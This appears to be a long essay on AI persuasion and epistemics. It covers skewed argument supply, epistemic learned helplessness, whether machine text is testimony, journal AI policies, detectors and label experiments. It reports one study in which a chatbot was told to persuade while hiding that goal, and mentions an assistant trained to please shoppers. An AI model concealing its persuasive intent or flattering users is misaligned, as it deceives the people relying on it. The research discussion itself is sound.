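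McKenna describes a "marketplace of arguments", where universities, newspapers and ordinary people supply the arguments a society uses to discuss an issue. Ideally, it offers a representative sample of the good arguments on every side. AI could distort that sample because it can produce arguments in huge numbers and only a few companies have the resources to build the leading systems. Those companies could then shape the balance of arguments on any issue. Even companies with good intentions could distort it, since they might be wrong about which side is right.

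As with a lobbyist's selected facts, checking each argument doesn't protect readers from a skewed selection. If there are ten equally good arguments on each side of the debate over drug imports, but readers see nine for and two against, they will end up much too confident that imports are a good idea. Someone who knows that a lobbyist wrote a message can at least look for the other side's arguments, but these are harder to find when they are rare everywhere.

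But AI also makes the missing arguments easy to produce. Anyone who has read nine arguments for imports can ask a chatbot for the best nine against. Access to persuasive AI may not be limited to a few companies' customers. In the 2025 experiments, a small open model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a second model selected its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. They also point out that the companies behind the best models could decide which positions those models can be used to argue for, which would give the companies influence even if everybody had equal access.

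I think this makes McKenna's worry strongest where people use the same few chatbots and don't ask for the other side.

 

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns that people and AI systems learn from each other's output, which can shrink the range of ideas both draw on without anyone planning it.

A rule that AI may persuade people only of true things would be hard to apply when people disagree about what is true. McKenna imagines a health agency that operates under such a rule and uses a chatbot to promote a new vaccine. People who doubt that the vaccine is safe will say the agency is breaking the rule, and somebody would have to decide whether the vaccine is safe before the rule could be applied.

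### Mistakes nobody can check

An AI could also mislead people without anyone intending it. *Alignment* usually means getting AI systems to do what their developers or users want. The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger danger from persuasive technology may come after people have solved alignment in this narrow sense, if they are still not "philosophically competent" enough to handle powerful persuasion. Its author is unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat.

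A helpful and honest AI might make a brilliant case for the wrong answer to whether a very large population of fairly happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones. If a government adopted a mistaken policy on drug imports, people would eventually notice the mistake in patients' bills. But a government could act on a mistake about the value of populations for centuries, because no measurement would reveal it.

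The usual safeguards do little to help. The AI has no hidden aim to disclose, and the argument may contain few facts to check. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers mostly disagree about the premises. Training could make things worse. If developers asked philosophers to grade the AI's arguments and rewarded high grades, they would train it to convince philosophers, just as training for user satisfaction taught the shopping assistant to please shoppers.

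Human philosophers can make persuasive mistakes too, but they rarely persuade all their colleagues, and the remaining disagreement gives others a reason to be careful. An AI that could persuade nearly everyone would leave little such disagreement, whether or not it was right. People do defer to AI advice on moral questions, though not blindly (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026).

### Refusing to be moved

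One response is to stop listening to clever arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. Since most of those theories had to be false, Alexander concluded that feeling convinced was no guide to ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

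AI makes it easy for readers to test whether finding an argument convincing is a reliable sign that it is true. A reader can ask a model to argue for five incompatible explanations of the same event. If all five arguments are convincing, at least four of the explanations are false, and the reader learns not to rely on feeling convinced about this subject. If only one is convincing, the feeling may be some evidence of truth, although the model may have argued less well for the others.

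Alexander says that ignoring such arguments is correct Bayesian reasoning, because false ones are as convincing as true ones. That is true, but it doesn't justify Alexander's further proposal to refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Someone who gave a claim a 10% chance before hearing a worthless argument for it should still give it a 10% chance afterward, not zero.

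The policy has a serious downside when arguments for true conclusions are even somewhat more convincing than arguments for false ones. Suppose a reader sees 100 arguments for surprising conclusions, and ten of the conclusions are true. The reader finds 90% of the arguments for true conclusions convincing and 30% of those for false ones. An expert the reader could consult would independently approve 90% of the true conclusions and 5% of the false ones.

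| Policy | True conclusions accepted | False conclusions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever is convincing | 9 | 27 |
| Accept nothing surprising | 0 | 0 |
| Accept what is convincing and has the expert's approval | About 8 | About 1 |

Refusing everything avoids 27 errors but misses nine truths that the reader would otherwise have accepted. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A convincing argument here has a 25% chance of being right, which is too low to believe it but high enough to justify checking an important claim. If the conclusion is that a reader's medicine is dangerous, for example, the reader should call a pharmacist. With a super-persuasive author, false conclusions would be convincing 90% of the time too. A convincing argument would then have only the original 10% chance of being right, so the reader would lose nothing by ignoring it.

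The conspiracy experiments allow a rough estimate of how refusing to be persuaded affects real people's beliefs. If the theories were all false, participants who refused to be moved by the chatbot without safeguards would have avoided an average rise of 13.7 points in false belief when it argued for a theory, or missed an average fall of 12.1 when it argued against one. Refusal therefore reduces false belief on average if fewer than about 53% of the chatbots that people meet argue for the truth. If 90% do, people who refuse to listen miss an average improvement of about 9.5 points. The right policy depends on who is likely to be talking, so a reader who knows nothing about the source can't choose well.

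Alexander doesn't recommend complete refusal, and still trusts reason in most cases outside fields that are both unfamiliar and full of deceptive arguments. Alexander also recognises that refusal could harm society. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. If everyone else stopped listening, those discoveries would never spread. Refusal also protects whatever a person already believes, including mistakes. For example, Alexander notes that the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird in some circles.

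People may also reject arguments selectively. Deller warns that super-persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards the conclusion one wants. Someone could dismiss every unwelcome argument on the grounds that machines can argue for anything, then ask a machine for excellent arguments for what they already think.

According to Alexander, doctors have a better version of the policy. They ignore exciting new studies until further trials and reviews confirm them, so an argument alone doesn't change their practice but enough evidence does. Because of this delay, some patients go without a treatment that the first study was right about. A reader who is unsure about drug imports could do something similar by deciding, before asking a chatbot, which published figures on prices and safety would change their mind.

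## Whether machine-written text counts as testimony

A reader who looks up published drug prices still has to trust whoever published them. Readers take most premises on someone's word in this way, and it is not obvious that text from a language model is anybody's word. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that it isn't. The argument runs roughly as follows:

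1. Readers care mainly about the thinking that produced a text, and not only about its words.
2. A person who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it and stay open to questions about it.
3. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it, and no author who stakes a reputation or answers questions.
4. Machine text that someone publishes as their own therefore can't do what readers rely on assertions to do.
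5. So people shouldn't publish it that way, and readers are unwise to read it as though a person had written it.

### Does the text screen off the thinking?

TsviBT defends the first premise by arguing that text does not screen off thought, meaning that what two people were thinking still matters even if they publish exactly the same words. Suppose two people each write that Canada inspects its drug factories as strictly as the United States does. One has spent a month comparing inspection reports and is right about such things 95% of the time. The other is guessing and is right 60% of the time. The claim deserves much more confidence when it comes from the first person.

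This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority, but the causal graphs are different. In Yudkowsky's graph, the argument stands between the truth and the expert's belief. A bare assertion has two separate causes:

Truth → Assertion ← Author's thinking

A reader who sees only an assertion can't tell how reliable the thinking behind it was. That thinking, like the author's authority, stops mattering only to the extent that the reader can check what the text says.

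TsviBT also wants readers to be able to trace claims to their origin. In one example, David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Suppose David starts at 50% confidence that Alice is dishonest, and a single report has a likelihood ratio of 3 for that claim. Two independent reports would raise his confidence to 90%, but if both merely repeat Eve, it should rise only to 75%. Machine text makes it easy to count one source several times, because ten people who paste in answers from the same model can look like ten independent witnesses.

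### Which premises are about truth?

The point about tracing and the claim that the author's thinking affects an assertion's reliability both concern truth. The second premise is mostly about how members of a community should treat each other. TsviBT wants to see how other people think, including the rough edges, and to find out what they want. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) similarly values the sense that a person is standing by their words. Someone who passes off a chatbot's message about drug imports as their own may deserve a complaint for breaking this norm, but breaking it doesn't change what the drugs cost.

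The norm helps people find the truth in the long run. Communities keep track of who has been right about what, and this record becomes useless if people can disown their mistakes by blaming a chatbot.

TsviBT also argues against posting machine text. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know that it is correct. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no reason to post it. The first point is right about factual claims. The second is much weaker, since someone who has spent a month studying inspection reports may still write poor English, and a corrected machine draft could be the clearest account available. The third is also weak, because people often need unsurprising information, such as how to renew a prescription.

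### Vouching, editing and answering questions

Some texts keep their value whoever wrote them. A commenter on TsviBT's essay compares two imaginary posts: a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, and a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a machine turned out to have generated both, the number would be as valuable as before but the accounts would be worthless, even if no reader could have told that a machine was involved. The fourth premise is therefore too broad.

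Most real cases also mix human and machine work. The same commenter discusses a LessWrong post that its author, Buck, produced with Claude and edited substantially. The post included remarks about Buck's teenage years, which would have been false testimony if the model had invented them. Buck then published the original draft, which contained the remarks word for word. TsviBT accepts that the objection to machine text gets weaker the more a person edits the text.

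People can also vouch for text they didn't write. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, reports the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum's principle that, other things equal, a writer may ask a language model to do whatever they may ask a human to do. This allows an AI to suggest cuts or check facts, but not to write an article for someone who then takes the credit. The author remains responsible for any mistakes, just as if a human assistant had made them.

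Vouching for a claim is good evidence only if the person would probably have refused had the claim been false. Suppose a careful person approves 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while someone who approves claims with little checking approves 99% and 90%. The careful person is 9.5 times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one, and the other person is only 1.1 times as likely. A reader sees only a name in either case, as happened when a lawyer put his name to a filing with fake citations.

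The third premise depends most on the date. TsviBT wrote that no mind behind the text would correct itself, run experiments or look for new information. A commenter objected at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written code and corrected itself while working on a science problem, although it learned nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT replied that models lacked the kind of investigation that creates interesting new concepts. Since then, AI has disproved the Jacobian and polynomial Hirsch conjectures, so the claim that models don't investigate is no longer plausible, even if they still rarely invent concepts. TsviBT's complaints that models use vague words and seldom admit ignorance also came from experience with 2025 systems.

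A model's ability to answer questions doesn't help readers much if they can't reach the copy that wrote the text. A fresh copy may defend a forum post well, but it won't have access to the original conversation. TsviBT's fallback argument is that even if language models have minds, the text they generate "is not your testimony" when you post it. This argument doesn't depend on the date. Better models therefore undermine the third premise, but they don't make it any more honest to pass off their work as one's own.

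### Can a machine testify for itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output could be the model's own testimony. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Bell (2026) writes that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and that today's AIs probably have no intentions.

One response is to change the concepts. Ori Freiman places AI output between human speech and instrument readings, and calls it "quasi-testimony". Weng Hong argues in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) that this middle category is unnecessary, and defends the idea of AI testimony. Bell prefers to keep the existing concepts and treat an AI as if it were a human testifier when that helps answer a particular question. For instance, to work out how a layperson should choose between two AI "experts" that disagree, we can start from what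 we know about choosing between human experts. The comparison can mislead where AI and human experts differ.

Deciding whether machine-written text counts as testimony would not settle how much a reader should believe it. People can get evidence from a thermometer, which does not testify, and they get little from a liar's testimony. A reader who gets the price of a Canadian medicine from a chatbot needs to know how often such answers are right.

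### Expert authorship as evidence

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gave a different reason to care who wrote a text. His argument concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence or reasoning is. He says that when an expert has written a text, this is stronger evidence that its view is worth thinking about than if a language model had generated the same words. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the argument at length.

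Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time, and they often can't follow the finer points outside their own speciality. They have to decide what to read, how far to trust the author on details, and how much to let the author's phrasing shape their own thinking. Experts' word choices reflect sensitivities that the experts themselves may not notice. Approving a model's draft is no substitute, because it is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page. (Schwitzgebel doesn't reject every use of language models in writing.)

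A commenter called Meme describes giving Claude a half-finished paper to continue and finding some of Claude's reasoning hard to follow. If a human had written the passage, Meme would have assumed that it made sense and would reward the effort of understanding it, but Meme did not have that confidence in Claude.

### Does peer review already supply the evidence?

Dale Miller replied that human authorship is useful evidence of whether a random unpublished paper is worth reading, but that it matters much less once a paper has appeared in a journal as good as *Ethics*. Publication there is itself strong evidence that the paper is worth reading.

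How much less the source matters depends on how strict the journal is. Suppose 30% of experts' papers and 10% of machine-written papers are worth reading, and a journal accepts 30% of the papers worth reading that it receives, whoever wrote them.

| What the reader knows | Chance an expert's paper is worth reading | Chance a machine's paper is |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 30% | 10% |
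| A journal that accepts 5% of poor papers published it | 72% | 40% |
| A journal that accepts 0.1% of poor papers published it | 99% | 97% |

Miller is right about the strictest journal, but in the middle row the gap between the two kinds of paper is wider than it was before review. Review multiplies the odds for both by the same amount, so the expert's paper keeps its advantage until both are close to certain. Another commenter, Grumpy Logician, says that published papers vary widely in quality even at top journals, which suggests that the middle row is more realistic. If fluent machine prose gets more poor papers past referees, the gap is even wider.

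Miller also asks how much a reader learns from the word "human" when they know nothing else about the author. The table compares machines with experts. If only 10% of papers by unknown humans are worth reading, the gap between those humans and machines disappears.

Schwitzgebel's argument works better for readers than for journals. A referee will read the paper anyway, so needs less of a hint about its quality. The author's expertise still helps with what the referee can't check, such as whether the paper describes an unfamiliar literature fairly.

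### Can anyone tell who wrote it?

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of experts' word choices but objects to making human authorship a requirement. Without a public way to verify who wrote a text, editors would have to rely on pledges and hunches, and authors they already trusted would have an advantage.

Unaided readers seem to be bad at spotting machine-written text. Matthew Braham shared a test with hotel reviews on which colleagues scored between 53% and 66%, when guessing would get about 50%. Software is much better. On its developers' own test data, an open-source detector called MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl ran MELD on nearly 12,000 published papers and estimated that about 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI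 assistance.

Suppose a journal gets 1,000 submissions, 120 of which contain AI text. A detector with those error rates would flag almost all of the 120 and about nine of the 880 written by humans. Roughly one accusation in 14 would be false, which is tolerable in a survey but not in a decision about someone's career. Noichl notes that the company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, reports that it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000. But it remains hard to tell whether an AI wrote a text or only edited or translated it, and many rules depend on that difference.

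Better detection also threatens anonymous review. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) describes a preprint in which Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 56% of private peer reviews from the text alone. A journal that used such a model to check whether a human wrote a paper might also learn who wrote it.

### Do experts still think better?

Schwitzgebel's argument relies on the claim that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". A commenter called Matt questions both parts and says that recent models seem good at grasping what a writer was trying to say.

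Philosophers' impressions can't settle this. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars who assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see a real difference, or they may have raised their standards because AI had met the old ones.

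A blind comparison would be more informative. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg 2026) reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-time prize in 2027 for essays in the philosophy of mind. Entrants may use AI, but they must remove anything that would reveal to the judges whether they did. Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* announces another contest, with a $3,000 first prize, for essays that are primarily AI-generated. That contest could show how good the best machine-written essays are, but its judges will have no human-written essays to compare them with.

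Schwitzgebel's view has some support even in mathematics, where AI is very strong. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, recalls talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the correct ones were so badly written.

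These judgements go out of date quickly. In the same discussion, Kris Rhodes wrote that a computer's claim to have solved the Riemann hypothesis was not worth reading, though it might be in a few years. By November, mathematicians were checking an AI's proof of the hypothesis.

### Deciding what to read

Much of this argument is about deciding what to read when there is too much. Patrick Lin, who also commented on Schwitzgebel's argument, suggests that busy readers can reasonably avoid anything written with AI. Otherwise they risk a "Gish gallop", in which someone produces arguments faster than anybody can answer them. Lin says this doesn't mean an AI-assisted post is bad or wrong.

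Suppose, using the figures from the table, that a reader receives 20 unreviewed papers by experts and 1,000 by machines, and has time to read ten. The reader will find about three good papers by reading ten from the experts, but only about one by reading ten from the machines. The reader should therefore start with the experts, even though the machines wrote about 100 of the 106 good papers. If 40 of the unread papers defend drug imports, the reader should not count them as 40 points in favour of imports or assume that the case for imports has failed.

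Triage by source has become more tempting because length is no longer a reliable filter. Before language models, a long and polished paper usually meant that somebody had cared enough to spend weeks on it. *Don't Let LLMs Write for You*, a forum post, describes giving up on a text at signs of AI much faster than over typos or a disliked ideology. The first reason it gives is that "human writing is evidence of human thinking". Journals face the same problem on a larger scale. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI-generated submissions have flooded some of them.

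If everyone skips machine-written papers, though, nobody will find the 100 good ones. Sometimes a quick look at the content works just as well, because a referee can reject a paper for its faults without knowing who wrote it. In *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Graham Harman says that papers he suspects of being AI-written generally have faults that would lead him to reject a human's paper too. In one, at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms.

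### What forums and journals have decided

Some rules on AI are about relations between people. Daily Nous expects commenters to be persons using their own words, and to disclose when an AI tool has translated or edited a comment. Daily Nous' *On the Use of AI in Comments* defends this as a way to protect conversation. This reason is close to TsviBT's second premise, and it doesn't imply that machine-written comments are less likely to be true.

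Others are about accountability. The *American Journal of Political Science* based its revised policy on accountability and transparency (AJPS 2026). The journal *Ethics* requires authors to disclose which AI tools they used and how. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025), Easwaran was still unsure how to interpret this requirement after reading an explanation of the policy. If readers mark down papers that admit to using AI, disclosure rules also put honest authors at a disadvantage, which gives authors a reason not to disclose. A comment on Schwitzgebel's argument cites a study in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed any AI assistance.

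The strictest journals require more than disclosure. Authors who submit to the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* must confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of their papers, and the journal reserves the right to retract any that break the rule. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* has a deliberately precautionary policy, based on the view that philosophy is something persons do for persons and aims at understanding rather than just producing truths (BJPS 2026). On that view, an editor could reject a machine-written paper while thinking that every claim in it was true. The policy also forbids referees and editors to share manuscripts with AI, including Pangram, one of the better detectors, so they can't use it to enforce the policy.

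*Philosophy & Public Affairs* tried the opposite approach in July 2026, when it knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who submitted it, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. Svensson (2026) explains in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that the article came with a report on how Goldstein had worked with Claude, but didn't list Claude as a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow it. Readers therefore knew far more about the article's origins than they would have learned from the word "AI" alone. The journal soon decided not to accept any more such articles, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored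 Content*.

### The case for publishing

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue in *Publishing Robots* that if an AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, because the main purpose of journals is to spread excellent philosophy. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. He explains this in a cover letter, but the referees and editors accept the paper before reading the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish the paper.

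The example works because everyone already knows the paper is excellent. Schwitzgebel is concerned with readers who don't yet know whether a paper is good and need help deciding whether to read it. Bob also can't submit 1,000 papers in a few weeks.

Eva and colleagues have a proposal that would help with both problems. Every AI-written paper would need a human sponsor, who would check its citations, judge its quality and vouch for it. Journals could also limit submissions, for example by letting each philosopher sponsor only one AI paper a year or requiring three sponsors for each paper. A philosopher who can sponsor only one paper a year has good reason to choose carefully, so sponsorship would be evidence that a paper deserves a referee's time.

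The proposal also gives readers someone to hold accountable. Eva and colleagues doubt that this is strictly necessary, since journals publish anonymous authors and dead ones. If an author died in an accident after a journal accepted their paper, the editors wouldn't withdraw it. But that author had a reputation to lose while writing the paper, which gave them a reason to get it right that a model without a sponsor doesn't have.

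The deeper disagreement is about what journals are for. Inframethodology (2026), a blog about academic writing, argues that good ideas will find an audience through working papers, seminars and emails whether or not journals publish them. If so, spreading excellent work can't be the main reason to have journals, and the editors of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* may be right to care about who does the philosophy. The case for publishing machine-written papers is strongest when referees can check them thoroughly, as with a proof in decision theory, and much weaker when a paper relies on what its author has seen or felt.

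## How people judge arguments labelled as machine-written

Journals that require authors to disclose their use of AI leave readers to decide how to use this information. Researchers have tested how people respond, usually by showing everyone the same text and varying what people are told about its author. The results are easier to judge if we know how a rational reader would respond.

Suppose a reader should move 10 points on a 100-point scale if a person wrote a message, but only 6 if a machine did, because the reader takes some premises on trust and has reason to trust machines less. A reader who doesn't know who wrote it should move somewhere between 6 and 10 points.

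| Reader's confidence, after reading, that a machine wrote it | Movement with no label | Change on learning that a machine did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | −3.6 |
| 50% | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| 98% | 6.1 | −0.1 |

An identity label, which only marks a text or chat partner as AI, should therefore make almost no difference to people who have already guessed. It should make no difference to people who can check everything or who think machines are as reliable as people on the subject. So an experiment in which the label has no effect doesn't prove that people are careless.

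Disclosing intent means telling people what a message or chatbot is meant to make them believe, and by what method. This should usually have a larger effect than labelling an argument as machine-written, because a sender's aim affects which arguments readers see. Neither notice should normally make readers believe a conclusion less than they did before reading the argument, or change their judgement of whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises.

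### Lower ratings

The early experiments mostly asked people to rate texts. Before ChatGPT existed, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false (*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, 2022). On a scale from 1 to 4, people in the first experiment who thought an AI reporter had written the headlines rated them 0.08 points less accurate than people who thought a human had. In the second experiment, where everyone saw some headlines attributed to AI and some to humans, the difference was 0.15 points.

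In the first experiment, trust in the reporter fell from 3.30 to 2.57 on a five-point scale. That drop is 18% of the scale's range, compared with less than 3% for accuracy ratings. The AI tag lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made people a little more sceptical without clearly helping them tell the two apart.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, 3,861 randomly selected British adults surveyed in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but hardly changed support for it.

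These results don't establish that the label affected ratings but not persuasion. The article may not have persuaded anyone, in which case the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. This can't be ruled out because nobody measured support before participants read the article, and there was no group that didn't read one.

Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. This shrank the accuracy penalty by 0.16 points, which implies a penalty of roughly 0.08 for those who read the explanation and 0.24 for the others. Some of the distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity, and may have faded since 2024. The penalty was about the same whether the article listed only the policy's benefits or its drawbacks as well, although one-sidedness is a good reason to be suspicious.

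Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, found much larger differences. They showed dialogues to 199 people in the UK. In each dialogue, one fictional character shows another an argument, such as one for taking an invented stomach drug called Celunova. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second character was to follow the advice. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments.

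| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |
| An AI trained on the subject | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| An average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| A human expert | 77 | 69 | 73 |

Each row had only about 50 people, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But in health, even the average citizen did significantly better than an AI trained on medical data, which is hard to justify.

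Participants may have had some reason to discount the AI's arguments, because half of them read stories rather than statistics. The story about Celunova described a teacher called Maria whose stomach trouble cleared up. A citizen might know Maria, but an AI may have made her up, so a rational reader would discount an AI's stories more than its statistics. Teigen and colleagues found no clear sign of this in health or finance. In politics, statistics did significantly better than stories only when the source was the trained AI. But with about 25 people for each combination of source and argument, they could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

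Even a note saying that AI edited a message can make it seem less persuasive. In Karabelnicoff and Madsen's *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, professionals read emails in which one employee of a marketing agency advises another. Before and after reading, they rated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice. People had written all the emails, but half of the 232 participants in the analysis saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. The note reduced the change in ratings by about 7 points out of 100. A reliable sender added about 21 points compared with an unreliable one, and a strong argument added about 19 compared with a weak one. Both effects were about as large with the note as without it.

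So the participants still paid attention to who was writing and what they said. The 7-point penalty is harder to defend, since the colleague is still responsible for the advice. It also doesn't look like ordinary loss of trust in the sender. In the model by Hahn and colleagues, losing trust weakens a strong argument more than a weak one. Here the penalty was about the same for both, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Karabelnicoff and Madsen report that a Bayesian model accounted for about 86% of the variation in people's answers with or without the note. But the model includes only the sender and the argument, so it doesn't explain why ChatGPT's involvement should matter.

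In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it.

### Smaller changes in belief

Gallegos and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after they read policy messages, which raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who thought an expert AI had written the message than among those who thought a human policy expert had, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group's support rose 0.11 points more than that of people who saw no label. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

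Among the participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Over 90% of those who saw a label believed it. If participants trusted machines much less than they trusted people, the AI label should have made a visible difference.

But the results don't rule out a small discount. The 95% confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points from the AI label compared with the human label, which is almost a third of the average effect. Among people who believed their label, the estimated loss was 1.8 points and close to statistical significance. Older participants also reacted more negatively to the AI label than younger ones. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label matters most for policy, because a law on AI labels would leave human writing unlabelled. In that comparison, the interval includes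 a loss of at most 1.7 points.

Experiments have produced conflicting results. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

An AI label may even make readers more open to a message that contradicts their beliefs. *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,061 people. Someone in favour of vaccines, for instance, would read a case against them (Walsh, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, 2025). Everyone read the same arguments, which the researchers had prepared, but some people thought an AI had written them and others thought a person had.

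Lu and colleagues found that people were more receptive to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them. They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more information, and felt less hostile towards the other side. But people can be willing to listen without changing their minds, and the researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

This openness may be partly social, as *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* suggests that people worry less about losing face when a machine corrects them. Participants in the experiments by Lu and colleagues also thought that the AI was less biased and less intent on persuading them. That impression is a mistake if it leads people to ignore the instructions a machine may have received. A model told to make the case against vaccines is at least as one-sided as a human campaigner, and the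 word "AI" may make that harder to notice. Tormala told Walsh that the research doesn't show whether the information is accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

The benefit may not extend to news. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) asked 2,011 Americans to evaluate news stories from different sources. Participants were as negative about AI-attributed news as about news from the other political side, and strongly preferred sources that shared their views. This study measured trust and willingness to read a story, whereas participants in the other experiments had already read the argument. People might avoid an article attributed to AI but still be open to it once they are reading it.

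### What the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of notice in the same experiment. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults rated a policy, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had been good at persuading people to support them before.

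One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a warning that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and which position it would argue for. Their card included the text of those instructions, including the one to hide the chatbot's goal, and a note that it would use facts and expert opinions. The chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen.

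| Notice | Average rise in support, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Identity label | 13.1 |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 |

After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the identity label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, and they could rule out an effect much larger than 2 points in either direction. Adding the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, and its estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies.

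The identity label gave people almost no new information. When the researchers asked participants afterwards who they had talked to, 98% of the group without a label said an AI chatbot, and 30% of that group remembered seeing a label. Even if the other 2% would not have moved at all had they known, the label could have lowered the average by only about a quarter of a point. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would discount an argument on discovering that it came from a machine, because hardly anyone made that discovery. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is a better test, since most people without a label there hadn't guessed that an AI wrote the message.

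People reacted to the intent disclosure roughly as we would hope. They became more cautious but, on average, still moved towards the policy. As with other filtered evidence, how far they should have moved depends on how accurate the chatbot's facts were and what it left out.

About 16% of the people who saw the disclosure explicitly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, compared with 7% of those who saw no notice. The disclosure group also found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but they weren't significantly angrier. They stayed in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

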